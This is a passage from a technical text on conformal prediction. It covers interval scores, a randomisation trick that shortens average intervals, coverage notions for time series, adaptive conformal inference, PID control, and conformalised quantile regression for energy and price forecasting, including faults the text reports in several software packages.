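The shortest rule has the smallest mean width but not the best score. Its intervals are about 0.5 narrower on average than the oracle's, but its penalties are about 1.5 higher, mostly on volatile days.

Average scores are noisy because a few large misses contribute much of the total. Even when the oracle and the shortest rule are scored on the same days, it takes about 250 test days for the difference of 1.0 between their average scores to reach twice its standard error.

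### What a good score does not show

Many comparisons report the interval score alongside coverage and width, as Sabashvili (2026) does in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*. *CREDO* (2026), which proposes a method for regression intervals, also uses the score as a proxy for conditional coverage, because the true conditional quantiles minimise it.

That is reasonable when the methods use the same information, but misleading otherwise. In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, the climatological forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. Its exact 90% intervals would score 5.83 on average, against 4.13 for the ideal forecaster's. A forecaster who knows the state of the atmosphere but issues intervals of ±1.2 around it would cover only 77% of outcomes and score 4.64. This forecaster beats the climatological one despite its poor coverage because it has better information,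 so the interval score can't replace a coverage check.

The score is also lower, and therefore better, for equal-tailed intervals than for shorter ones with the same coverage. For the exponential waiting time with mean 1, the interval from 0.05 to 3.00 scores 3.97 and the interval from 0 to 2.30 scores 4.30, although both contain 90% of outcomes.

Brehmer and Gneiting proved that, for many classes of distributions, no score can reward the shortest interval in the way the interval score rewards the equal-tailed one. One of their examples uses two distributions:

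- The first has 90% of its probability spread evenly over 0 to 1, and the rest over 2 to 5. Its shortest 90% interval is [0, 1].
- The second has 90% spread evenly over 0 to 2, and the rest over 2 to 5. Its shortest 90% interval is [0, 2].

A suitable score would have to rate [0, 1] better than [0, 2] under the first distribution and worse under the second. An interval's expected score under a mixture of the two is the weighted average of its expected scores under each, so the two intervals would tie for some mixture. But [0, 2] is the shortest 90% interval for every such mixture, so a tie would contradict the requirement that the shortest interval score best. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a suitable score exists for mixtures of normal distributions.

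### A trick that shortens the average interval

Researchers often compare conformal methods by marginal coverage and average length alone. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, which appeared in January 2026, shows that a useless change to a method can shorten its average interval without lowering marginal coverage. In its example, two doctors know that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three quarters of patients, picked at random, "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 to 0". Both doctors' intervals cover 60% of patients, but Bob's average 3.75 years instead of 4.

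The general version, called the Prejudicial Trick in the paper, takes any conformal method and a probability p between 1 − α and 1. With probability p, it gives the method's interval at the higher coverage level (1 − α)/p. Otherwise it gives a zero-width interval at the point forecast. Coverage is still at least p × (1 − α)/p = 1 − α. Barber and colleagues' lower bound on width, described earlier, allows for the same kind of randomisation.

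If G(u) is the method's mean width at coverage level u, the trick's mean width is p × G((1 − α)/p). With u = (1 − α)/p, this equals (1 − α) × G(u)/u. The trick can therefore reduce the mean width whenever the width per unit of coverage, G(u)/u, is smaller at some level above 1 − α than at 1 − α.

Normal errors centred on zero don't satisfy this condition. Going from 90% to 95% coverage raises the width from 3.29 to 3.92, and G(u)/u from 3.66 to 4.13. But the condition can hold when the model has a large bias. Suppose a faulty model forecasts 10 on every calm day, when the outcome is centred on 0. The 90% interval is ±11.28 around the forecast and the 95% interval is ±11.64. Most of the width compensates for the bias, so the extra coverage adds little width. Issuing the 95% interval 94.7% of the time and a single point otherwise cuts the mean width from 22.6 to 22.1.

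The experiments used ten public data sets with a constant bias added to the labels, to imitate a badly specified model. With absolute-residual scores and a 90% target, the trick reduced the mean width on nine of them, by up to 5%, while coverage stayed at about 90%. For bicycle rentals, the mean width fell from 20.46 to 19.59. Nearly all of the original width compensated for the added bias of 10. With a bias four times larger, the trick reduced the mean width by about 3% to 4% on all ten data sets. It also shortened CQR intervals on all ten when the estimated quantiles were biased. These results show that the comparison can mislead, but they give little evidence of how often it does so with ordinary models.

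Checking coverage by group doesn't expose the trick, because the random choice doesn't depend on the input. Coverage in the worst group improved in most of the reported comparisons. In the bicycle data, coverage in the worst month rose from 82.6% to 85.7%, because the stricter level raised coverage in the poorly covered months more than the zero-width intervals lowered it.

The paper proposes a check called interval stability. It runs the method repeatedly on the same input and calibration data, computes the variance of the width, and averages this over inputs. A method that always returns the same interval scores zero. In the experiments, the trick scored above zero on every data set, but so did a locally scaled method whose scale model was retrained for each run, and the scaled method scored higher than the trick on two data sets. A positive score therefore shows that the width depends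 on chance, but not that chance is why the intervals are short.

A value of zero is also weak reassurance. The shortest rule in the running example always returns the same interval for the same input, so it passes the check even though it covers only 70% of outcomes on volatile days. A method that used the last decimal digit of the input to decide which inputs receive a zero-width interval would also pass, despite poor coverage for those inputs.

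The interval score penalises both versions heavily. Applying the trick to the faulty model on calm days raises the score from 23.5 to about 33, because each zero-width interval misses the outcome by about 10 units and so scores about 200. Grouping by width also reveals the trick, since the zero-width intervals almost never contain the outcome.

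## What coverage means for a time series

The guarantees and diagnostics described so far do not depend on the order of the cases. In a time series the order matters, because the forecaster calibrates on the past, predicts the next outcome, observes it and repeats. "90% coverage" can then mean several things, and a method that achieves one can do badly on the others.

### Why the order matters

Daily temperatures are not exchangeable, because hot days tend to follow one another and shuffling would scatter them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and two others. If a viral video triples a website's traffic on 1 December, errors from January to November are far too small to calibrate December's intervals. Share prices go through calm periods and panics, so a threshold calibrated in a calm period is too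 small in a panic.

A trend can make split conformal prediction fail completely. Suppose a model that is never retrained falls a little further behind a rising series each month, so each new error is the largest so far. The threshold q is one of the earlier errors, so every finite interval misses the true value. The rank argument does not hold here because the newest score always has the highest rank.

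The model can also introduce dependence. Barber and Pananjady (2025) point out in *Predictive inference for time series* that when a model forecasts from the last few observations, its scores are not exchangeable even if the data are.

### Coverage at one time, in the long run and given the past

Let C_t be the interval for time t. A forecaster might want any of these:

- Coverage at one time is the probability that C_t contains the outcome Y_t, averaged over all the histories that could have led up to time t. This is marginal coverage for a single date.
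- Long-run coverage is the fraction of time steps in one sequence at which the interval contained the outcome. It concerns only the history that actually happened.
- Coverage given the past is the probability that C_t contains Y_t once everything before time t is known.

For exchangeable data, the probability of coverage at each time step and the long-run share of outcomes covered are nearly the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that if the forecaster recalibrates after every outcome, misses at different times are independent, because the rank of the newest score does not depend on how the earlier scores ranked among themselves. Long-run coverage therefore settles near the nominal level, as the share of heads settles near one half in repeated tosses of a fair coin.

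Coverage given the past is also close to the target level when the cases are independent draws from one distribution. It is then the same as coverage given one calibration set, which varies little from set to set when the sets are large.

For other series, the three kinds of coverage can differ widely. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) note in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* that, without any assumptions about the sequence, guaranteeing coverage at a single time requires infinite intervals. Of the three, a forecaster can guarantee only long-run coverage for every sequence.

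### Misses that come in clusters

Suppose the regimes in the running example now come in spells. A calm spell lasts 80 days on average and a volatile one 20 days, and a spell's chance of ending doesn't change from day to day. Volatile days still make up 20% of the total, and the constant-width interval of ±2.82 still covers 90% of outcomes overall.

A typical volatile spell of 20 days contains 9.6 misses on average, and a typical calm spell of 80 days contains 0.4. The total is 10 misses in 100 days, as intended, but nearly all of them fall in the 20 volatile days.

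The interval has the right marginal coverage at a single time, because a date in the distant future has a 20% chance of being volatile. Its coverage conditional on the past is wrong, however. If yesterday was volatile, today has a 95% chance of being volatile too, and the interval covers today's outcome only 54% of the time. If yesterday was calm, it covers today's outcome 99% of the time.

Clustering also makes average coverage converge more slowly to its long-run value. Coverage over 1,000 days has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points in this example, compared with just under one point for independent misses. Almost a quarter of 100-day windows contain no volatile day, and a forecaster who checks the intervals in such a window will see coverage close to 100%.

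### Why plain split conformal often works anyway

Researchers have often found that split conformal prediction comes close to its nominal coverage on time series, although the proof of its coverage guarantee does not apply to them. Barber and Pananjady explain this with a quantity they call the switch coefficient.

The switch coefficient measures how much the distribution of a series of scores changes when two pieces of the series are swapped. The series consists of the n calibration scores followed by the new score. Cutting it just after a calibration score and swapping the two pieces puts that score last, where the new score was. If the scores are exchangeable, this does not change the distribution. To weaken the effect of dependence across the cut, Barber and Pananjady also delete a gap of τ scores between the two pieces in both the original and the swapped versions. The switch coefficient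 is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two versions, calculated for each calibration score and then averaged.

In a stationary series, whose joint distribution does not change over time, both versions consist of two stretches of the same lengths and differ only in how one stretch depends on the other. If the gap is longer than the memory of the series, the stretches are almost independent in both versions, so the coefficient is close to zero.

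When a model fitted on separate data uses no past values in its forecasts, coverage at one time is at least

1 − α − [τ/(n + 1) + switch coefficient for gap τ]

for whichever τ gives the smallest loss. The first term is the price of deleting τ scores, which can change a score's rank by at most τ places.

Barber and Pananjady simulated outcomes equal to a known function plus noise. The noise at each time was the sum of the latest t + 1 independent normal draws. Noise values more than t steps apart share no draws, so they are independent. The forecaster knew the function and calibrated its intervals on n past residuals. Averaged over a million runs for each setting, coverage was 90% when t was 0 and lower otherwise, and the shortfall from 90% looked proportional to t/n.

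The bound matches this pattern. When the gap τ equals t, the switch coefficient is zero, so the loss is at most t/(n + 1). For t = 10 and 999 calibration cases, the loss is at most one percentage point.

*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022), by Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, gives an earlier, much looser bound, with a coverage loss of order √(t/n) for a series with memory t. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is ten percentage points in the same example, and reducing it to one point takes about 100,000 calibration cases.

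Barber and Pananjady also prove that their bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, because for some series the loss is at least (1 − α)/4 times the bound, or 22.5% of it at the 90% level. If no two scores are equal, a similar bound limits how far coverage can exceed the nominal level. Using the last L observations in each forecast adds roughly L/n to the possible loss. Training the model on the earlier part of the same series adds a little more, because the first calibration scores are close in time to the training data.

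In the running example with spells, the bound allows coverage to drop by about 7 percentage points with 1,000 calibration days and 1.1 with 10,000. These figures are for coverage at a single time. Coverage the day after a volatile day is still 54% with any amount of data.

The jackknife, which reuses data by leaving out one case at a time, can fail badly even on a series with very short memory. In *Leave a Window Out*, Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026) simulated a series in which only neighbouring values were dependent, with 200 cases and a nearest-neighbour model. Split conformal prediction's coverage stayed near 90%, but the jackknife's fell far below that when the outcome had many dimensions. This is probably because the observations on either side of the omitted case share some of its noise, which makes the model's error there too small. Their remedy, which also leaves out a window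 of observations after the case, brought coverage back to a level similar to split conformal prediction's, with smaller prediction regions.

All this assumes that the distribution stays the same over time. Stocker and colleagues conclude that distribution shifts are the real problem, because results for short memory offer little protection against them. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage when the distribution drifts, and lets the forecaster reduce that loss by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one, such as recent cases. However, the bound depends on how much the distribution of the scores changes when the new case is swapped with a single earlier one. Barber and Pananjady point out that this change can be large in a strongly autocorrelated series, even without drift.

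### Adaptive conformal inference

A forecaster who expects the distribution to shift can adjust the intervals in response to misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for this, usually shortened to ACI. The forecaster keeps a working miss rate α_t, which starts at α, and issues the conformal interval at level 1 − α_t. After seeing the outcome, the forecaster updates the working rate:

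α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it covered, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.9γ and widens the next interval. A covered outcome raises the rate by 0.1γ and narrows the next interval, so nine covered outcomes cancel one miss.

By convention, the interval is infinite when α_t is below 0 and empty when α_t is above 1. The long-run guarantee depends on this convention and has a two-step proof.

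α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update changes it by less than γ. When it falls below 0, the interval is infinite and must cover the outcome, so the next update raises it. When it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it.

Second, adding up the updates over T steps gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ × (αT − number of misses)

so the number of misses differs from αT by exactly (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ. Both working rates lie in a bounded range, which gives

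|miss rate over T steps − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for every sequence of outcomes, with no assumptions about its distribution. Long-run coverage therefore approaches the nominal level as T grows.

The guarantee tightens slowly when the step size is small. With α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, the bound is 181/T. It falls to one percentage point after 18,100 steps, or about 70 years of trading days. With γ = 0.05, this takes 1,900 steps.

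The bound allows far more overcoverage than undercoverage, however, because the working rate starts much closer to 0 than to 1. By the same calculation, the number of misses can exceed 10% of the steps by at most 21 with γ = 0.005, and by at most 3 with γ = 0.05.

A large step size limits the excess misses tightly, but at the cost of erratic intervals. The table below follows three straight misses in the running example, assuming a long calibration record that contains both regimes in their usual proportions:

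| | Working rate, γ = 0.05 | Half-width | Working rate, γ = 0.005 | Half-width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.100 | 2.82 | 0.1000 | 2.82 |
| After one miss | 0.055 | 4.37 | 0.0955 | 2.93 |
| After two misses | 0.010 | 7.84 | 0.0910 | 3.05 |
| After three misses | −0.035 | infinite | 0.0865 | 3.18 |

With γ = 0.05, the third miss makes the next interval infinite. Each infinite interval covers the outcome and raises the working rate by only 0.005, so the intervals remain infinite for seven days.

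With γ = 0.005, the intervals barely widen. Over a 20-day volatile spell, the working rate falls from 0.1 to about 0.07 on average, and coverage rises from 52% to only about 66%. The intervals then narrow during the next calm spell. ACI reacts only after misses, so its intervals tend to be too narrow when volatility begins and too wide after it ends.

Gibbs and Candès also bound the average squared gap between coverage at a single time and the nominal level. They assume that a hidden state, such as the regime here, drives the distribution, and that the algorithm has run long enough to settle down. Their bound is smallest when γ is proportional to the square root of the average daily change in the ideal working rate. In the running example this gives a step size of about 0.09, because the ideal rate jumps between 0.22 on calm days and 0.02 on volatile ones. Starting from a working rate of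 0.1, two misses in a row would then make the interval infinite. The bound is too weak to be informative here, since it is tightest when shifts are small.

In their main experiment, Gibbs and Candès predicted the squared daily returns of 12 stocks, using a standard volatility model refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. Split conformal intervals with a fixed level sometimes had coverage far from 90%, for example for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage varied no more than it would if misses were independent. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, which are long enough to hide clusters of misses that last a few weeks.

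### The guarantee and its trivial solutions

A forecaster can achieve long-run coverage without looking at the data, by predicting the whole real line on nine days out of ten and the empty set on the tenth. Exactly 90% of the intervals then contain the outcome. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a version that uses the largest possible interval on 90% of the steps and a zero-width interval on the rest. Over T steps, its coverage is within 1/T of the nominal level.

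Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, describe the problem as the difference between two gaps: the distance of average coverage from the target, and the average distance of each day's coverage from the target. For the nine-in-ten rule, average coverage is exactly 90%, so the first gap is zero. But coverage is 10 points too high on nine days and 90 points too low on the tenth, so the second gap is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 points.

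A forecaster could also predict the whole line with 90% probability each day and the empty set otherwise. This rule has 90% coverage given the past data on every day, just as it had 90% conditional coverage at every input in the impossibility theorem. Liang and colleagues rule it out by also conditioning on the random choice, which makes coverage either 100% or 0%.

ACI can turn into this trivial rule. Suppose that after traffic triples, the forecaster in the website example keeps using the calibration scores from January to November, and every finite interval misses. Each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9γ. Once the rate is negative, ACI issues infinite intervals, each of which raises the rate by 0.1γ. In the long run, ACI issues nine infinite intervals for every miss, so its coverage is the promised 90%.

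Refreshing the calibration scores avoids this failure, but the long-run guarantee holds whether or not they are refreshed. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, study how to choose which past errors to calibrate on. They separate the ACI identity from the rest of their theory because it holds for any choice, and so is no evidence that a choice is good.

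One response is to require more than long-run coverage. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a method whose coverage is also correct among steps that share a threshold, and within groups of inputs chosen in advance. The nine-in-ten rule fails the threshold requirement because its coverage is 100% on days when the interval is the whole line and 0% on the others. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) applies the same idea to calibration on a fixed data set.

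Another response is to require a low pinball loss, the loss that quantile regression minimises. A standard goal in online learning is for the average loss to approach that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight, which the trivial rule does not achieve. But a low loss does not imply correct coverage. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, discuss a series whose score is always the same number S, and a forecaster who uses the threshold S + 1/√t at time t. The extra loss per step shrinks to zero, yet the interval never misses, so long-run coverage is 100%. They prove that a stricter version of the loss criterion does imply correct long-run coverage.

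### Controlling the threshold directly

ACI produces infinite intervals because it adjusts a miss rate, which can soon fall from 0.1 to 0. Conformal PID control, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani proposed in 2023, adjusts the threshold directly. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three parts of a standard engineering controller.

The proportional part, quantile tracking, updates the threshold by

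q_{t+1} = q_t + η(miss_t − α)

where η is a step size in the units of the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set it to a tenth of the largest recent score. If that score is 10 in the running example, the step is 1, and three straight misses raise the threshold from 2.82 to 5.52 instead of making it infinite. If the scores lie between −b and b and the threshold starts at 0, the miss rate over T steps is within (b + η)/(ηT) of α. The forecaster doesn't need to know b.

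The integral part adds a correction that depends on how far the running total of misses is above or below its target. The correction becomes infinite once the total drifts far enough, which extends the long-run guarantee to scores of any size but makes infinite intervals possible again. The derivative part is a second model, called a scorecaster, that forecasts the next threshold from patterns in past errors. The long-run guarantee holds for any scorecaster with bounded forecasts, even if those forecasts are inaccurate.

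A good scorecaster can widen the intervals before a miss. In four-week-ahead forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in California, the 80% intervals used for official US communications missed in 8 of 10 weeks in the winter of 2020–21. PID control missed in 3 of those weeks, because its scorecaster learned from errors in other states. When past errors contain no pattern, a scorecaster only adds noise. On Amazon's share price, it made coverage and widths less stable in some cases.

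Intervals with similar long-run coverage can differ in width. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, ran 343 PID controllers on the same simulated forecasts. Long-run coverage was between 90.1% and 90.9% for all of them. A standard setting had a mean width of 0.360, compared with 0.348 for the narrowest controller with at least 90% coverage.

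### The cost of a tight long-run average

Choosing the step size is hard because the forecaster does not know how fast the distribution will change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, tunes the step size automatically by giving more weight to step sizes that have done well recently. It also bounds the error in coverage over short periods, without assuming a hidden state.

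With any constant step size, the intervals keep changing even if the distribution never does. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study a version of ACI that updates the threshold directly. They point out that each outcome moves the threshold by at least a fixed amount, so the method's coverage given the past keeps fluctuating.

Any method with a tight long-run guarantee will sometimes widen intervals that were already correct. An ideal forecaster whose intervals always have exactly 90% coverage given the past will average 100 misses in 1,000 days, with a standard deviation of 9.5. ACI with γ = 0.05 never exceeds the 10% rate by more than 3 misses. To stay within that limit, it has to widen its intervals whenever chance produces a few extra misses, even if they already had the right coverage.

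For independent data from one distribution, Gui and colleagues count the days, out of T, on which only one of two intervals, a method's or the ideal forecaster's, covers the outcome. For split conformal prediction, this count is proportional to √T. A method can match this rate while keeping its long-run coverage within a constant times 1/√T of the nominal level on every sequence. Any tighter coverage requirement raises the count. If long-run coverage has to be within a constant times 1/T of the nominal level, as in ACI's guarantee, the count grows in proportion to T in the worst case. Gui and colleagues' method uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when long-run coverage would otherwise fall outside the allowed range.

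Liang and colleagues aim for coverage given the past instead of a long-run guarantee for arbitrary sequences. They assume the data are independent over time but allow the distribution to change. Their algorithm keeps one threshold for a whole round, then resets it from that round's scores. Each round is three times as long as the last, but if misses become too frequent or too rare, the algorithm goes back to short rounds. With N abrupt changes in T steps, the average gap between coverage given the past and 90% is of order √((N + 1)/T), ignoring logarithms. No method that uses only past scores can achieve a faster rate in the worst case.

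### Scores that follow the regime

A forecaster can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a better score. In their stock experiment, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the volatility the model predicted for that day. When they used the raw error, the coverage of ACI swung much more widely around 90%.

In the running example, the input shows in advance whether a day will be volatile. Dividing each error by the standard deviation for that day's regime gives scores with the same distribution every day. These scores are also independent if the outcomes are independent given the regimes. Split conformal prediction then has 90% coverage on any single day, and close to 90% both in the long run and conditional on the past, without adjusting its intervals after misses.

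A forecaster who sees only yesterday's regime does best with an interval of about ±1.68 after a calm day and ±6.48 after a volatile one. These intervals have 90% coverage given the past, and their mean width of 5.28 is almost the same as the oracle's 5.26. But on the first day of a volatile spell they cover the outcome only 33% of the time, because the switch can't be predicted from the past.

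## Conformalised quantile regression for time-series forecasting

In the running example with spells, a forecaster who knows yesterday's regime can issue intervals that are almost as short on average as the oracle's. In a real series nobody labels the regimes, so a quantile model has to infer tomorrow's spread from recent values, the calendar and other forecasts. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) then uses later data to correct the model's intervals. The algorithm is the same as for independent cases, but the forecaster has to choose which past errors to calibrate on, and that choice affects coverage and width.

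### Inputs and the order of the data

A forecast can only use inputs available when it is issued. In the German day-ahead electricity market, one auction sets all 24 hourly prices for the next day. Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, train separate neural networks for each hour of the day. The inputs include the price at the same hour one, two and seven days earlier, the previous day's highest and lowest prices, forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output, and the day of the week. Fuel prices come from two days earlier, because those are the latest closing prices available. These networks produce point forecasts, which a second model turns into quantiles, but a quantile model could use the same inputs directly.

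Inputs that indicate uncertainty are especially useful for setting the interval's width. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2026) predicts the output of Belgian offshore wind farms from five weather forecasts. The inputs also include the forecasts for the hours before and after, and the mean and standard deviation across the five. When the weather forecasts disagree, the wind is probably harder to predict, so the standard deviation helps the quantile model set the interval's width.

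The training and calibration data should be split chronologically. Bruninx and colleagues train on 2021 and 2022, calibrate on 2023 and test on 2024. A random split would scatter calibration hours among the training hours. Because neighbouring hours have similar weather and similar errors, the model would have been trained on near-copies of its calibration cases, and its errors on them would be too small.

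Manokhin found a forecasting package, conformal-tights, that draws its calibration rows at random in this way. On 2,184 test hours of the project's own example, the package's 90% intervals for one-step-ahead forecasts covered 86.8% of outcomes. The random draw may not be the only cause of the shortfall, because the package also reports the narrower of two calibrated intervals. Choosing the narrower interval was enough on its own to lower coverage to about 87% on ordinary data sets with 5,000 rows.

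### A separate threshold for each horizon

Most forecasters predict several steps at once, such as the next seven days. The right interval depends on the horizon, meaning the number of steps ahead. In the running example, the best 90% intervals for a forecaster who knows only today's regime are:

| Days ahead | Half-width after a calm day | Half-width after a volatile day | Mean width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
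| 1 | 1.68 | 6.48 | 5.28 |
| 7 | 1.90 | 5.89 | 5.39 |
| 30 | 2.52 | 4.00 | 5.63 |

Today's regime is less useful for predicting the distant future, so the two intervals move towards the constant ±2.82 as the forecast horizon grows. At 30 days, the mean width is almost the same as the constant rule's 5.64.

In many other series the errors also grow with the horizon. If a series moves by an independent standard normal step each day, the error of the best forecast has a standard deviation of √h at h days. If a forecaster pools the errors for horizons of one to seven days, the single 90% threshold is 3.31. Coverage is then 99.9% one day ahead, where the interval is twice as wide as 90% coverage requires, and only 79% seven days ahead.

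The remedy is to keep the scores for each horizon separate. Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, an R package for this task, store every past error by the date of the forecast and its horizon. A forecaster using CQR can proceed as follows:

1. Fit a quantile model for each horizon on the oldest block of data.
2. On each later day, issue the raw lower and upper quantiles for every horizon and store them.
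3. When an outcome arrives, compute the CQR score of every stored forecast for that day, and file each score under its horizon.
4. For each horizon, work out the usual CQR correction from the latest scores and apply it to the new raw interval.
5. Repeat every day, refitting the quantile models from time to time.

A 30-day forecast has no score until 30 days after it is issued, while a volatile spell in the example lasts 20 days on average. The spell is therefore usually over before the first 30-day forecast issued during it has a score.

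### How far back to calibrate

A long calibration window gives a stable threshold, and a short one follows changes in the series. Suppose a quantile model has learned the two regimes exactly, and the standard deviation then rises by half in both regimes and stays there. The raw intervals now cover 73% of outcomes. A hundred days after the change, CQR gives the following results, ignoring chance variation in the threshold:

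| Calibration window | Current coverage | Mean width | Standard deviation of coverage if nothing had changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 days | 90% | 7.3 | 3.0 points |
| 200 days | 84% | 6.4 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 days | 75% | 5.5 | 0.9 points |

The 1,000-day window still consists mostly of old scores, so it has hardly adjusted. The 100-day window has fully adjusted, but always using it triples the random variation in coverage during the quiet years.

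A window can also be far too short. Manokhin tested the forecasting library statsforecast, whose conformal intervals by default use only two past errors for each horizon. The test covered 1,500 consecutive forecast dates on three public series, with simple point forecasts up to seven days or 24 hours ahead. These intervals use absolute errors, not CQR scores, but the effect of the window is the same. Each cell gives coverage at a 90% target, then the median width in the units of the series:

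| Series | Two errors | Ten errors | All past errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily births in the United States | 61.1%, 518 | 80.8%, 890 | 91.0%, 1,234 |
| Daily flow of the Saugeen River | 66.0%, 10.7 | 79.2%, 29.0 | 91.3%, 74.8 |
| Hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia | 64.7%, 1,015 | 82.4%, 1,839 | 90.8%, 2,393 |

If the errors are exchangeable, the larger of two errors covers the next one at most two-thirds of the time, so no finite interval built from two errors can be called a 90% interval. With ten errors, the library interpolates to a value just above the second largest, when it should take the largest. The last column comes from Manokhin's package, pyconformal, which applies the correct rank at each horizon and recalibrates at every date. Its intervals are much wider, but a user who picked the default for its narrowness would get an interval that misses more than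 a third of the time. When pyconformal used only the latest 200 errors for each horizon, coverage was 88.4% to 89.6%, so using fewer errors did not improve coverage on these series.

### Calibration by hour, season or weather

Forecast errors often depend on the time of day. A forecaster can calibrate each hour of the day separately, as Lipiecki and Uniejewski do with their 364-day window. This leaves 364 scores for each threshold instead of the 8,736 from pooling all hours. If the scores were independent, the standard deviation of coverage would rise from 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, a small increase that is usually worth accepting for intervals that fit the hour.

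Coverage can vary as much by season as by hour. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), Chen and colleagues calibrated a recurrent neural network's quantile forecasts of Singapore's day-ahead prices. Coverage met the 90% target in every season, ranging from 90.5% to 99.1%, but the intervals in the season with 99.1% coverage were far too wide. If the errors were normally distributed, an interval with 99.1% coverage would be about 59% wider than one with 90%.

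Instead of using fixed groups, *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2025) weights each past CQR score by how closely its conditions match those of the new forecast, so scores from cloudy afternoons count most when forecasting a cloudy afternoon. The conditions include recent output, the time of day and year, the position of the hour between sunrise and sunset, and weather forecasts.

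They tested the method on the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's day-ahead solar forecasts for 2019, which give quantiles for 1,149 solar sites and for the totals of three American grids: ERCOT in Texas, MISO in the Midwest and SPP in the Great Plains. They first calibrated on data from January and February, then recalibrated every day. The table shows coverage in daylight hours at a 90% target, then mean interval width as a percentage of capacity. The last column is for the version whose weights fall smoothly with distance.

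| Forecasts | Raw quantiles | CQR | CQR with weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERCOT total | 77.5%, 19.3 | 89.1%, 22.6 | 90.1%, 21.7 |
| MISO total | 82.1%, 12.6 | 93.3%, 13.0 | 91.9%, 9.0 |
| SPP total | 80.9%, 13.9 | 89.9%, 14.9 | 90.7%, 10.3 |
| ERCOT, 226 sites | 47.9%, 20.7 | 90.1%, 48.0 | 89.8%, 46.2 |
| MISO, 751 sites | 71.2%, 20.4 | 91.2%, 25.1 | 90.4%, 22.6 |
| SPP, 172 sites | 58.8%, 21.0 | 89.3%, 36.5 | 90.4%, 31.3 |

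Plain CQR repaired coverage almost everywhere, but it widened the intervals by very different amounts. For the MISO total, coverage rose by 11 points while the width grew by less than half a percentage point of capacity, so many outcomes must have fallen just outside the raw intervals. The interval score did not improve at all. For individual Texan sites, the calibrated interval spans almost half of the plant's capacity. That width accurately reflects a poor forecast, but an operator may not be able to do much with it.

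Weighting helped most where the raw forecasts were already fairly good. On the MISO total, it made the intervals 31% narrower than CQR's and cut the interval score by a quarter. The gain was small in Texas, perhaps because the weather forecasts were missing there. The weights also use information, such as recent output, that a better quantile model could have included.

### Adaptive updates

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) combines easily with CQR. The forecaster takes the threshold from the CQR scores at the working level instead of at 90%, and adjusts that level after each outcome according to whether the interval contained it. With several horizons, the forecaster keeps a separate working level for each and updates it only once the outcome is known. Wang and Girolimetto point out that the long-run guarantee of ACI is established only for one-step forecasts. Methods that adjust the threshold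 directly have a long-run guarantee at each horizon, with an error bound that loosens as the delay grows.

Feedback can restore coverage when a forecaster drifts. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* cites a study of European day-ahead markets in which a controller with proportional and integral terms raised coverage from about 74% back to its 80% target.

ACI doesn't always help. In the solar experiments, it covered only 72.8% of outcomes at the Texan sites, against 90.1% for plain CQR. Its intervals were also narrower, with a mean width of 33.6% of capacity against 48.0%. Moradi and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.001. With the smallest, the guarantee allows about 1,000 excess misses, more than a quarter of the roughly 3,800 daylight hours in the test, so the result doesn't contradict the theory. But if ACI had started from the same scores as CQR,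 its initial coverage should have been similar, so the small steps probably don't fully explain the shortfall.

In pyconformal's tests on the three public series, a multi-step controller reached 89.3% to 89.9% coverage without any adjustment for autocorrelated errors. Its median widths were 1.6 to 3 times those of plain calibration at each horizon. The median width was 2,025 against 1,234 for births, and 5,941 against 2,393 for electricity.

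Manokhin found that two widely used packages, MAPIE and TorchCP, can lose the guarantee because they keep ACI's working level between 0 and 1. A miss near the boundary then lowers the level by less than a full step, so the next interval can miss again. On three drifting sequences, MAPIE missed 13.7%, 19.8% and 33.4% of outcomes, above the theorem's limit of 10.6%. Without the restriction, the miss rate was 10.1%. The restriction rarely takes effect on stable data, so the fault hardly shows there.

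### From one step to a whole path

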